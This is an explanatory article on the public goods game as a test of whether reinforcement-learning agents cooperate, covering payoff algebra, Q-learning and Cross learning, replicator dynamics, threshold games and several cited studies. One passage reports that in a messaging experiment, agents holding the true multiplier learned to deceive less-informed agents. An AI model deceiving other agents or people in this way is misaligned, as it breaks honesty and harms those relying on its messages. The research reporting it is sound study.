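# The public goods game as a test of whether reinforcement-learning agents cooperate or defect

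## The public goods game and the agents that learn to play it

In the public goods game, any number of players each decide whether to pay into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and every player then takes an equal share, including those who paid nothing. The group earns most when everyone pays, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others put in. Economists and psychologists have used games like this since around 1970 to find out whether people will pay for things that benefit everybody, such as clean air or public television.

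Researchers now also give the game to artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent begins with no knowledge of the payoffs. It contributes in some rounds and not in others, receives a reward after each, and gradually comes to favour whichever action has earned it more. Game theory predicts that a self-interested player will contribute nothing. It is less obvious that a learning agent will do the same, because it does not reason through the argument behind that prediction. It learns only from its rewards, which depend mostly on what the other agents do.

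### The payoffs

In the standard version, each of N players either cooperates by paying 1 into a pool or defects by keeping the money. The pool grows by a factor r, called the multiplier, and is split equally among all N players. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) both set r between 1 and N. Because r is greater than 1, everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. But because r is less than N, a player who pays 1 gets back less than 1 from that payment, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do.

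Pick one player and suppose that j of the other players cooperate. If this player defects, the pool holds j before it grows and rj afterwards, so the player earns

rj/N.

If the player cooperates, the pool holds j + 1, and the player has spent 1, which leaves

r(j + 1)/N − 1.

Subtract the second payoff from the first and the terms in j cancel:

rj/N − [r(j + 1)/N − 1] = 1 − r/N.

This is the gain from defecting. A player who contributes 1 gets back r/N, the per-capita return, and loses the rest. Since j has dropped out, defecting earns more whatever the other players do, as long as r is below N, which makes it a dominant action. But if all N players defect, the pool stays empty and each earns 0. If they all cooperated, each would earn rN/N − 1 = r − 1, which is more than 0 whenever r is above 1.

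A group of five with a multiplier of 3 makes a convenient example.

| Other players who cooperate (j) | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Each player earns 2 if all five cooperate and 0 if all five defect. The highest payoff in the table, 2.4, goes to a lone defector among four cooperators. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 0.4 but earns each of the other four players 0.6, so the group's total payoff rises by 2, which is r − 1. This is true however many of the others cooperate, so the total is highest when everyone cooperates.

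*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of experiments with people, gives an example in which four students have $5 each and can put any part of it in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar in the envelope therefore returns 50 cents to the student who gave it and 50 cents to each of the other three. Each student does best by giving nothing, but if all four gave everything, they would go home with $10 each.

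The students in this example can also give part of their money. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give a payoff formula that covers this case. A player receives r/N times the sum of all contributions, minus the player's own contribution, where each contribution can be any amount from 0 to 1. Giving half as much halves both the cost and the return from that contribution, so the best amount to give is still zero when r is below N. Many simulations allow only contributions of 0 or 1, so each agent just has to learn whether to contribute.

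### How the share of cooperators moves everyone's reward

In the table, both payoffs rise by 0.6 with each additional cooperator. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling drew games of this type as two curves plotted against the number of other people who cooperate. One curve gives the payoff from defecting, and a lower one gives the payoff from cooperating. Both rise to the right and they never cross. Each payoff depends only on how many others cooperate, not on which individuals do.

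Schelling allowed the gap between the curves to widen or narrow as more people cooperate. In the linear game the curves are parallel straight lines, so the temptation to defect is the same however many others cooperate. Schelling also emphasized the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating when everyone else defects. In the table above that size is two, because two cooperators among three defectors earn 0.2 each, more than the 0 they would get if nobody contributed. The three defectors earn 1.2 each.

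For a very large population it is easier to work with the share of cooperators than with their number. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, write this share as ψ, a number between 0 and 1, and use a game in which

a defector earns 1.5ψ, and a cooperator earns 1.5ψ − 0.5.

These are the payoffs of a linear game with a contribution of 0.5, a multiplier of 3 and a very large number of players. If a share ψ of the population contributes 0.5 each, the pool contains 0.5ψ per player, and tripling it gives 1.5ψ. With so many players, r/N is practically zero, so cooperators get back almost nothing from their own contribution, and a player who defects gains the full 0.5.

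The average reward in this population comes out very neatly. A share ψ earns the cooperator's payoff and a share 1 − ψ earns the defector's, so the average is

ψ(1.5ψ − 0.5) + (1 − ψ)(1.5ψ) = ψ.

The average reward equals ψ, the share of cooperators. When half the population cooperates, defectors earn 0.75, cooperators earn 0.25, and the average is 0.5. Cooperators break even when a third of the population cooperates and earn a negative reward below that. If agents switch to defection one after another, each gains almost exactly 0.5, but the average reward falls toward 0. How far it falls depends on the learning rule, even though defection is dominant at every value of ψ.

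### Free riding

The game comes out of an old argument in economics about free riding, which means enjoying a public good without helping to pay for it. Ledyard traces the argument to Lindahl in 1919 and Samuelson in 1954. Mancur Olson later treated free riding as a problem of collective action and Garrett Hardin as the tragedy of the commons, while social psychologists spoke of social dilemmas. One of these psychologists, Dawes (1973), in *The Commons Dilemma Game*, gave the example of drivers who each decide whether to buy an anti-pollution device. A driver who doesn't buy one keeps all the money saved, but everyone shares the dirty air. There was very little data on free riding for a long time. Peter Bohm ran an early test in Stockholm in 1969, with a television programme as the public good. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames then began a long series of experiments, and *Economists Free Ride,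 Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reviews them. Their subjects divided tokens between an "individual exchange", which paid a fixed return to the investor, and a "group exchange", which paid every member regardless of who had invested. Marwell and Ames separated a weak free-rider hypothesis (groups will provide less than the best amount) from a strong one (groups will provide virtually nothing). In their basic experiment, high school students put 42% of their tokens into the group exchange, which fits the weak hypothesis but not the strong one. This was not quite the linear game, because the payoffs rose in steps and, as Ledyard points out, a few extra tokens could sometimes pay for themselves. In 1984 Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas identified the per-capita return as an important quantity and varied it separately from group size.

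### What the game tests that a two-player game does not

Mintz and Fu note that most earlier work on reinforcement learning in social dilemmas used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The public goods game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when N = 2 and r = 1.5. Under the formulas above, two cooperators then earn 0.5 each, two defectors earn 0, and when the players differ, the defector earns 0.75 and the cooperator loses 0.25. Doubling these payoffs gives 1, 0, 1.5 and −0.5, which is one instance of the prisoner's dilemma that Zheng and colleagues give as standard.

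In a public goods game with three or more players, a player cannot punish or reward one of the others without affecting the rest. In a repeated two-player game, a player can answer defection with defection, and the loss falls on the partner who caused it. Geng and colleagues prove that two learning agents can sustain cooperation this way, provided that they remember the last round and give enough weight to future rewards. But in a public goods group of five, a player who stops contributing in order to punish one defector takes 0.6 from that defector and 0.6 from each of the three players who did nothing wrong. So if agents in a public goods game do cooperate, it will not be because each has trained a particular partner to cooperate.

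The game also has a known solution to compare the agents' behavior with. When r is below N and the players meet once, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Marwell and Ames asked seven specialists what theory predicted for their own version of the game. Six made a prediction, and five of these agreed that theory supported the strong free-rider hypothesis. Four of the five said that it predicted no investment at all, although most of the panel expected real people to invest somewhat more. An experimenter can therefore state in advance what learning agents should do if they learn to take the better action, and measure how far they fall short of it. This prediction applies to a single round. When agents remember earlier rounds, one agent's choice can change what others do later, and the dominance argument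 alone does not determine the outcome.

An agent's own choice also has little effect on its reward. In the group of five, it changes the agent's payoff by 0.4, while the other four members' choices can change it by 2.4. A learner therefore has to detect a small, steady difference among large swings unrelated to its own action. Mintz and Fu simulated five learners in two versions of the game. Each contribution of 1 returned 0.9 to every player in one version, making contributing slightly worse than not contributing, and 1.1 in the other, making it slightly better. The two versions could produce similar levels of cooperation, which Mintz and Fu attribute to the other group members mostly determining each player's payoff.

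Group size can also vary, and the same formula covers three players or a million. The experimenter can change N and r separately, and how this affects the strength of the temptation to defect depends on which one changes.

### How a reinforcement learner works

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which an agent improves its behaviour by acting and observing the results. In each round of the public goods game, the agent chooses an action, to cooperate or defect, and receives its payoff as a reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, so that actions that have brought higher rewards become more likely.

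One widely used method, Q-learning, does this by keeping a running estimate of what each action is worth. The estimate is the action's Q-value. After each round the agent corrects the Q-value of the action it has just taken:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q available next − old Q).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new reward moves the estimate. At 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the new figure, and at 1 the new figure replaces the old estimate completely. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0 only the current round's reward counts, and with γ = 0.9 a reward in the next round is worth nine tenths of the same reward now.

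"Best Q available next" refers to the agent's next state. A state is whatever the agent observes before it acts. In the group of five, it might be the number of others who cooperated in the last round, which gives five possible states and, with two actions in each, a table of ten Q-values. Zheng and colleagues observe that the choice of state strongly affects what an agent can learn, because too little information leaves the agent unaware of its surroundings and too much can exceed a realistic memory. Many studies of the public goods game use no state at all. Mintz and Fu use stateless agents because the group's membership keeps changing, which makes a meaningful state hard to define. Hu and colleagues also use stateless agents, since every round in their model is a fresh play of the same game. Such an agent has just two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Its current action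 does not affect its situation in the next round, so Hu and colleagues drop the term for future rewards.

An agent that always took the action with the higher Q-value might settle on a bad one after a few unlucky rounds and never find out. It therefore needs to explore by sometimes trying the action that currently looks worse. In the ε-greedy method, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the higher Q-value. With two actions, half of the random picks land on the favoured action, so at ε = 0.1 an agent that has correctly learned to defect will still cooperate in 5% of rounds. In the Boltzmann method, each action gets a weight of e raised to the power βQ, and the agent chooses in proportion to the weights. When the inverse temperature β is zero, the agent chooses both actions with equal probability, and when β is very large, it almost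 always takes the one with the higher Q-value. For any β above zero, the agent explores more often when the Q-values are closer together.

Hu and colleagues study independent learners, agents that learn only from reward signals and neither observe nor model the other agents. This keeps the method simple however many agents there are. But each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and they are all learning at once, so the reward for a given action keeps shifting. As a result, many of the mathematical guarantees that hold for a single learner in a fixed environment no longer apply.

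A short calculation with the group of five shows how such an agent can go wrong. Let both Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate be 0.1. In one round the agent and three others cooperate. It earns 1.4, and its Q-value for cooperation rises to 0.14. In the next round it defects and only one other player cooperates. It earns 0.6, and its Q-value for defection rises to 0.06. Its estimate for cooperation is now more than twice its estimate for defection, even though defecting earns 0.4 more than cooperating in either round. The dominance proof compares the two payoffs for the same j, but the agent observes only one of them in each round. Over many rounds these accidents should even out if the agent tries both actions often enough and the others' behaviour is unrelated to its own choice, but neither condition is guaranteed when everyone is learning.

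### Learning from one's own rewards and copying others

Much of the older theory of cooperation uses agents that imitate rather than learn by reinforcement. They compare their earnings with those of others and copy those who do better. Zheng and colleagues describe imitation as looking outward and reinforcement learning as introspective, or "learning from consequences". An imitator has to know the actions and earnings of other agents, while an independent learner needs only its own reward. People seem to do some of each. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that imitation accounts for about 62% of people's strategic choices. They also cite experiments in which people respond to what others do but not to what others earn, contrary to the usual imitation model.

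Imitation and learning from one's own experience can be hard to tell apart in a whole population. Geng and colleagues point out that continuous-time models of both can take the form of the replicator equation, in which an action spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. They also warn that a mechanism that supports cooperation among imitators may not support it among agents that learn from their own experience.

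The payoff table supports the warning. If three of the five players cooperate, everyone's share of the pool is 1.8, so the two defectors earn 1.8 and the three cooperators earn 0.8. The difference is 1, the full contribution. But a cooperator who switched to defecting would earn 1.2, a gain of only 0.4, because the pool would shrink. An imitator compares two players' payoffs in one round, while a learner with accurate estimates compares the payoffs of its own two actions. If the multiplier rises to 6, these comparisons favor different actions. Each contribution now returns 1.2 to the player who makes it, so cooperation is the dominant action and an accurate learner should cooperate. In any mixed group, however, defectors still earn 1 more than cooperators, so an agent that copies the highest earner in its group will defect.

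## Setting the payoffs and the group size

In the linear game, a player gains 1 − r/N by defecting, where r is the multiplier and N is the group size. If an experimenter enlarges the group and keeps r fixed, defection becomes more tempting because each player gets back a smaller share of their own contribution. Keeping the per-capita return r/N fixed leaves the gain from defecting unchanged, but r then has to grow with the group, which makes full cooperation worth much more.

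| Players (N) | Gain from defecting, r = 3 | Payoff if all cooperate, r = 3 | Gain from defecting, r/N = 0.6 | Payoff if all cooperate, r/N = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 | 17 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.4 | 179 |

If r is fixed at 3, the gain from defecting rises toward the full contribution of 1 as the group size N grows. The minimum number of players who can gain by cooperating together while everyone else defects also rises, from 2 in a group of 5 to 11 in a group of 30. If r/N is fixed at 0.6 instead, two cooperators are enough at any group size.

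Two studies of "larger groups" can therefore find opposite effects. Shank, Kashima and colleagues demonstrated this in *Dilemma of Dilemmas* with 390 people in 99 groups. In each of 31 rounds, players chose whether to keep 100 points or contribute them. Some played in pairs, with a multiplier of 1.2 or 1.6. Others played in groups of five, with either the same multiplier as the pairs or the same per-capita return. The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative.

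| Multiplier in the pairs | Pairs | Groups of five, same multiplier | Groups of five, same per-capita return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35% | 16% | 60% |
| 1.6 | 63% | 24% | 61% |

The fall from 35% to 16% narrowly missed statistical significance, but the pattern fits the earlier experiments that Shank and colleagues review. Yamagishi found less cooperation in larger groups when the multiplier was held fixed. Isaac and Walker instead fixed the per-capita return. They found that groups of ten cooperated more than groups of four when the return was low, with little difference when it was high.

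People may care what the rest of the group earns, which gives them a reason to cooperate more when a contribution helps more players. An independent learner has no such reason to cooperate more in a larger group if r/N is fixed, but the others' choices move its reward much more, which makes the 0.4 harder to detect. A study that varies group size should therefore state both r and r/N at every size. Papers differ in which of the two they report. Mintz and Fu's linear game has a per-capita return of 0.9, which is a multiplier of 4.5 in their group of five. A reader who mistook 0.9 for the multiplier would wrongly conclude that even full cooperation loses money.

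### Comparing two actions or two players

Learners and imitators can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example of five players and a multiplier of 6, cooperation is dominant, but defectors still earn more than cooperators. If three of the five cooperate, each cooperator earns 2.6 and each defector earns 3.6. Imitators in this fixed group will copy the defectors until everyone earns 0, when each could have earned 5 if all had cooperated.

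Most imitation models draw their groups from a larger population. If that population is very large, imitators all defect when r is below the group size and all cooperate when r is above it, according to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017). A learner faces the same boundary. Populations of ordinary size fall in between, and one can calculate exactly where.

Suppose that i of Z agents cooperate and that the experimenter draws groups of N at random. A cooperator's N − 1 partners come from the other Z − 1 agents, of whom i − 1 cooperate. A defector's partners also come from Z − 1 agents, but i of them cooperate, so defectors meet slightly more cooperators. The average payoffs are

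defector: (r/N) × (N − 1)i/(Z − 1)

cooperator: (r/N) × [1 + (N − 1)(i − 1)/(Z − 1)] − 1.

Subtract the cooperator's payoff from the defector's and i cancels, leaving

1 − (r/N) × [1 − (N − 1)/(Z − 1)] = 1 − (r/N)(Z − N)/(Z − 1).

*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (2021) credits the payoff formulas to Hauert and colleagues in 2007. When the group is the whole population (Z = N), defectors are ahead by the full contribution of 1. As Z grows, their lead approaches 1 − r/N. For five players and a multiplier of 6, defectors lead by 0.33 in a population of 10 and by 0.05 in a population of 20. The lead is exactly 0 at 25, and cooperators are ahead by 0.15 at 100. With the same payoffs, imitators are therefore pushed toward defection in a population of 20 and toward cooperation in a population of 100, while an accurate independent learner should cooperate in both.

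When r is below N, defectors earn more than cooperators at every population size, but the size of their lead affects how large an incentive cooperation needs. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) models an institution that pays imitators a bonus for cooperating. The bonus must exceed the defectors' lead for cooperation to be the more common outcome in the long run. With a multiplier of 3, groups of five and a population of 20, the lead is 0.53. A bonus of 0.45 would be too small for these imitators, but more than enough for learners, who gain only 0.4 by defecting.

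### Multipliers that agents cannot see clearly

Some studies train the same agents on both dilemmas and games that are not dilemmas. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) used a two-player game with multipliers from 0.5 to 3.5. When the multiplier is below 1, contributing lowers the pair's total payoff. Between 1 and 2 the game is a dilemma, and above 2 contributing is the dominant action. In each training epoch, two agents from a pool of ten played 200 rounds with a newly drawn multiplier.

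Ordinary Q-learners that saw the multiplier learned to defect at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and to cooperate at 3.5. Orzan and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, on the whole range of multipliers. These agents cooperated 78% of the time at 1.5, where defection is dominant. The researchers suggest that experience with the higher multipliers may have carried over, since a single network handles them all. This is plausible because the multiplier averages 2 across the training range, which makes the average gain from defecting zero. High cooperation at 1.5 may then reflect the other games in the training set more than the dilemma itself.

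The researchers next added random noise, with a standard deviation of 2, to the multiplier that each agent saw. Cooperation fell from 78% to 16% at a multiplier of 1.5 and from 98% to 40% at 3.5. Some of the fall at 3.5 was unavoidable, because noise can make a high multiplier look low. An agent that knew the training range and the size of the noise would do best to cooperate whenever it saw a multiplier above 2. It would cooperate about 77% of the time at 3.5 and 40% of the time at 1.5. The trained agents cooperated far less than that, which was against even their own interests.

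In *Learning in public goods games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2025) let agents learn to send messages. Messaging could raise cooperation when all the agents were equally uncertain about the multiplier. When only some were uncertain, the agents that had the true value learned to deceive the others.

### Thresholds and pivotal players

Some public goods are worth nothing until enough people pay for them. Let b(k) be what each player receives when k players pay, before subtracting the cost of 1. A player who defects while j others pay saves 1 but gives up the step from b(j) to b(j + 1), so the gain from defecting is

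1 − [b(j + 1) − b(j)].

In the linear game, every step equals r/N. With a threshold, one step can be larger than 1. A player at that step is pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group gets the good. Defection is no longer dominant, because a pivotal player earns more by contributing.

One of Mintz and Fu's simulations had five players, a cost of 1 for contributing, and the reward list [0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6], which gives what each player receives when zero to five players contribute.

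| Others who pay (j) | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from paying | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

This game is a coordination problem, although Mintz and Fu call it a public goods game. A player does better by paying if at least two others pay, and by defecting otherwise. The game has one equilibrium where nobody pays and everyone earns 0, and another where everybody pays and earns 5. If each of the others pays with probability p, paying is better on average once p exceeds about 0.39. Agents that start by choosing at random, with p = 0.5, are past that point. If they end up cooperating, they have found the better equilibrium by following their own rewards, without resisting a temptation to free ride.

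The incentives are different when the good has a fixed value. Suppose everyone receives V if at least three of five players pay, and nothing otherwise. If each player pays with probability p, one player's payment makes a difference only when exactly two of the other four pay, which has a probability of 6p²(1 − p)², or 0.375 at most. Paying is worthwhile on average only if V times this probability exceeds the payment of 1, so V must be above 2.67. With V = 2, it is still an equilibrium for three particular players to pay and the other two not to, since each payer would lose by stopping. But if all five pay with the same probability, each does better by paying less often, for any probability above zero.

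*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) reports that when the cost of contributing is high enough, more cooperation evolves with low or high thresholds than with intermediate ones. The chance of being pivotal also helps explain this result. In a group of five, a player is certain to be pivotal at a threshold of one if nobody else contributes, and at a threshold of five if everybody else does. The chance is at most about 0.42 at thresholds of two and four, and at most 0.375 at three.

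Meylahn (2024), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning in the all-or-nothing public goods game on networks*, studied the extreme case in which the good is provided only if every member contributes. A defector keeps 1 for certain. A contributor receives a randomly drawn reward if everyone else contributes, and nothing otherwise. Unlike independent learners, these agents keep a running estimate of how often others contribute. Meylahn placed 50 of them on a circle, where they played with their nearest neighbours, and ran each group size 500 times. Everyone ended up contributing in all runs with groups of three, in 51% of runs with groups of five, and in none with groups of seven or nine.

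The change at five comes from Meylahn's choice of rewards. An agent that expects each neighbour to contribute half the time contributes 71% of the time in a group of three, 50% in a group of five and 35% in a group of seven. Expectations therefore tend to rise in small groups and fall in large ones. A different distribution of rewards would move the change to another group size.

A threshold can also be hard to spot when a game has several stages. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) includes a three-player public-goods game with two stages. Contributing in the first stage costs 0.22. The first player to contribute saves 0.175 in other costs, and so loses overall. The second saves the same amount and also raises the chance of a favourable second stage from 20% to 85%. Defection is dominant in the second stage, and when everyone defects, the favourable version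 costs each player 0.37 less. This makes the second contribution worth about another 0.24, so it is profitable unless the agent gives the future very little weight. A third contribution brings the contributor nothing.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten language-model agents each contribute up to 20 tokens a round toward a hidden threshold of 800. Once their combined contributions reach it, each agent receives 40 tokens in every remaining round, and further contributions bring no added benefit. The group can reach the threshold in four rounds if everyone contributes the maximum, while one agent contributing alone would need forty. The gain from defecting in a game like this depends on how many rounds remain and how much the group has already contributed, so calculating it for a single round would be misleading.

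### A threshold with risk and unequal wealth

Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, studied a game in which the public good is avoiding a disaster. Each player pays either nothing or a tenth of their wealth. If the group's payments fall short of its target, a disaster occurs with a set probability (0.3 in the main version) and destroys 70% of each player's remaining wealth.

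The population had 200 agents, who played in random groups of six. A fifth of the agents were rich and together held half the wealth, so each rich agent had 2.5 and each poor agent had 0.625. A group's contributions had to total at least 0.3 to meet the target. One rich and one poor agent could reach it together, but in a group with no rich members, five of the six had to contribute.

Merhej and colleagues count the game as a dilemma when the fraction each player pays is smaller than the expected loss from the disaster. The main version qualifies because players pay 0.1, while a 0.3 probability of losing 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21. At a disaster probability of 0.1, the expected loss is only 0.07, so they no longer count the game as a dilemma. However, the agents' reward was the change in the logarithm of their wealth. On that scale, paying lowers the reward by 0.105 and the expected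 loss at a probability of 0.1 is 0.120, so full cooperation is still slightly better than full defection. The test for a dilemma should use the rewards the agents receive.

The agents learned by keeping a score for each action, adding each reward to the score of the action they had taken, and letting old scores fade. The researchers compared them with the best equilibrium in which all rich agents contribute with one probability and all poor agents with another. In that equilibrium, at disaster probabilities of 0.3 and above, the rich always contributed and the poor contributed at most 40% of the time. Among the learners, the rich contributed 60–80% of the time and the poor 40–50%, and fewer groups reached the target than in the equilibrium. The learners relied too little on the rich, whose contributions did most to reach the target. Free riding alone does not explain the difference, because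 the poor contributed more than they did in the equilibrium.

Inequality also lowered the success rate compared with a population of equally wealthy learners. About a quarter of the groups had no rich members. At a disaster probability of 0.3, where poor agents contributed 41% of the time, only 4.5% of these groups reached the target. Earlier work had found that inequality could help imitators cooperate if rich and poor copied one another, so the effect of inequality may depend on the learning rule. Varying the group size from 2 to 10 players made little difference. The target rose in proportion to group size, which made each contribution count for less, but all-poor groups also became rarer. These results come from five runs per setting.

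### Checking the game before running it

An experimenter can find most of these problems with a short calculation before running anything.

1. For every j from 0 to N − 1, write down what an agent receives from cooperating and from defecting, in the units that the learning rule uses. If payments affect later rounds, include their effect on later rewards.
2. Subtract to find the gain from defecting at each j. Repeat this for every group size and multiplier in the study.
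3. Check that everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
4. If the agents imitate, also compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors in a population of size Z.
5. Look at the signs of the gains from defecting, in order from j = 0.

| Signs of the gain from defecting | Example with five players | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Linear, r = 3 | A dilemma, if step 3 holds |
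| All negative | Linear, r = 6 | Cooperation is dominant |
| Positive, then negative | [0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6] | Coordination: all pay or nobody pays |
| Positive, negative, positive | [0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4] | Nobody pays, or just enough players do |

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) proves that when the gains from switching change sign at most twice, their signs are enough to work out which kinds of population dynamics are possible. An experimenter can locate a tipping point by averaging the gains over j, the number of cooperators among the other group members, with each gain weighted by how likely that j is at a given share of cooperators in the population. The average changes sign at the tipping point, and the experimenter should check which side of it the agents start on.

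## Why simple reinforcement leads a population to defect

The linear game has no tipping point, because defection is dominant whenever the multiplier is below the group size. Whether an independent learner learns to defect depends on how its learning rule adds up rewards over many rounds. For a simple rule called Cross learning, one can derive the answer mathematically, first for a single agent and then for a whole population.

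### Cross learning

John Cross proposed the rule in a 1973 paper on economic behaviour. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen et al., 2015) describes it as one of the most basic reinforcement learning algorithms. A Cross learner stores only the probability of each action, with no Q-values. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it just took in proportion to the reward.

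Let x be the agent's probability of cooperating, c the reward for cooperating and d the reward for defecting. If the agent cooperates, then

new x = x + αc(1 − x).

If it defects, then

new x = x − αdx.

The step size α sets how far one reward moves the probability, much like the learning rate in Q-learning. Cross's original rule has a step size of 1.

In the large population described earlier, a defector earns 1.5ψ and a cooperator earns 1.5ψ − 0.5, where ψ is the share of cooperators. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator earns c = 0.25 and a defector earns d = 0.75. Consider an agent that cooperates with probability 0.5 and has a step size of 0.01. If it cooperates, that probability rises to 0.50125, even though cooperating is the worse action, because any positive reward reinforces the action that earned it. If it defects, the probability falls to 0.49625. The probability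 of cooperating falls on average only because the reward for defecting is three times as large and so moves the probability three times as far.

### From one update to the replicator equation

The agent cooperates with probability x and defects with probability 1 − x, so the average change in x over one round is

x × αc(1 − x) − (1 − x) × αdx = −α(d − c)x(1 − x).

In the example, this is −0.00125. The gain from defecting, which is the difference between the two rewards, determines the average direction of the agent's updates, even though the agent never compares the rewards. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half and shrinks toward zero as x approaches 0 or 1, so an agent that cooperates 99% of the time learns slowly because it rarely tries defection.

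In any single run the agent's path also depends on chance. Smaller steps reduce this effect. Count time in units of 1/α rounds, so that one unit is 100 rounds at a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 rounds at 0.001. Over the first unit, the average changes take the agent from 0.5 to about 0.38 at either step size. Chance typically moves it about 0.02 up or down from there at the larger step size, and less than 0.01 at the smaller one. As the step size approaches zero, the chance part vanishes and the agent follows

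dx/dt = −(d − c)x(1 − x).

This is the replicator equation for two actions. The agent's average reward is xc + (1 − x)d, so the reward for cooperating exceeds the average by (1 − x)(c − d). Multiplying this difference by x gives the right-hand side above.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation in this limit. They started from a learning theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in the 1950s, and presented the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory. In biology, x is the share of a population that belongs to one type, and it changes because some types reproduce faster, whereas for a Cross learner x is a probability inside a single agent. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*,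 list several other reinforcement schemes that also lead to the replicator equation.

The theorem, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) states it in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and shows that the learning process stays close to the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time. It doesn't guarantee that a learner with a fixed step size, if run forever, will end up where the equation does. Ianni similarly notes in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* that this whole family of results gives only a partial account of long-run behaviour. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin also found that when their conditions fail, the limit includes a second effect, called probability matching, alongside the replicator equation.

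Over finite runs, Cross learners can follow the replicator equation very closely. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of these learners with a step size of 0.001 in three two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. From several starting points, the learners' action probabilities followed the paths that the equation gives.

### How long defection takes

In the large population, d − c is 0.5 whatever the share of cooperators. The solution is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting, x/(1 − x). The logarithm of the odds changes at the rate (dx/dt)/[x(1 − x)], which equals −0.5. Therefore

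odds at time t = starting odds × e^(−0.5t).

An agent that starts with a 50% probability of cooperating has odds of 1. Its probability falls to 1%, or odds of 1/99, when 0.5t equals the natural logarithm of 99 (about 4.6), which takes about 9.2 time units. Dividing by the step size gives the number of rounds, which is about 920 at a step size of 0.01 and 9,200 at 0.001.

For small groups too, dividing 4.6 by the gain from defecting gives the time for the probability of cooperating to fall from one half to 1%. In a group of five with a multiplier of 3, the gain is 0.4 and the time is 11.5 units. With a per-capita return of 0.9, as in one of Mintz and Fu's games, the gain is 0.1 and a Cross learner would need 46 units, or 4,600 rounds at a step size of 0.01. If the multiplier exceeds the group size, the gain is negative and the odds of cooperating grow.

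The average reward equals the share of cooperators, so if everyone in the large population starts out cooperating with probability one half, the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.01 over those 9.2 units.

### A model of the whole population

Agents can start with different probabilities of cooperating. One could write a separate equation for each of n agents, but in most games each agent's rewards depend on the share of cooperators, and hence on every other agent's probability. The n equations are then coupled, and none can be solved alone. Hu and colleagues call such a system intractable for large n. The difficulty is more with mathematical analysis than with computing power, since *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* describes direct simulations of 200,000 agents learning at once. But each simulation is one random run, and it can be hard to tell which of its features are due to chance.

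Hu and colleagues instead track how many agents have each probability of cooperating. They describe the population by a density p(x, t), a curve over the values of x from 0 to 1. The area under the curve between 0.2 and 0.3, for example, is the share of agents whose probability of cooperating lies in that range at time t. Their Theorem 1 gives a single equation for how the curve changes. For Cross learners it is

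∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x [p(x, t) × v(x, t)],

where v is the speed dx/dt of an agent at x. Physicists call this a continuity equation and use it for fluids. It expresses the fact that agents move along the line from 0 to 1 but never appear or disappear, so the share in any interval changes only when agents cross its ends.

Suppose the agents' starting probabilities of cooperating are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 10% of the agents lie between 0.2 and 0.3. In the large-population game, an agent's probability x changes at a speed of −0.5x(1 − x), which is −0.105 at 0.3 and −0.08 at 0.2. Agents therefore enter this interval at the top at a rate of 10.5% of the population per time unit and leave it at the bottom at 8%, so the interval's share of the population initially grows by 2.5 percentage points per time unit. The share between 0.7 and 0.8 initially shrinks at the same rate.

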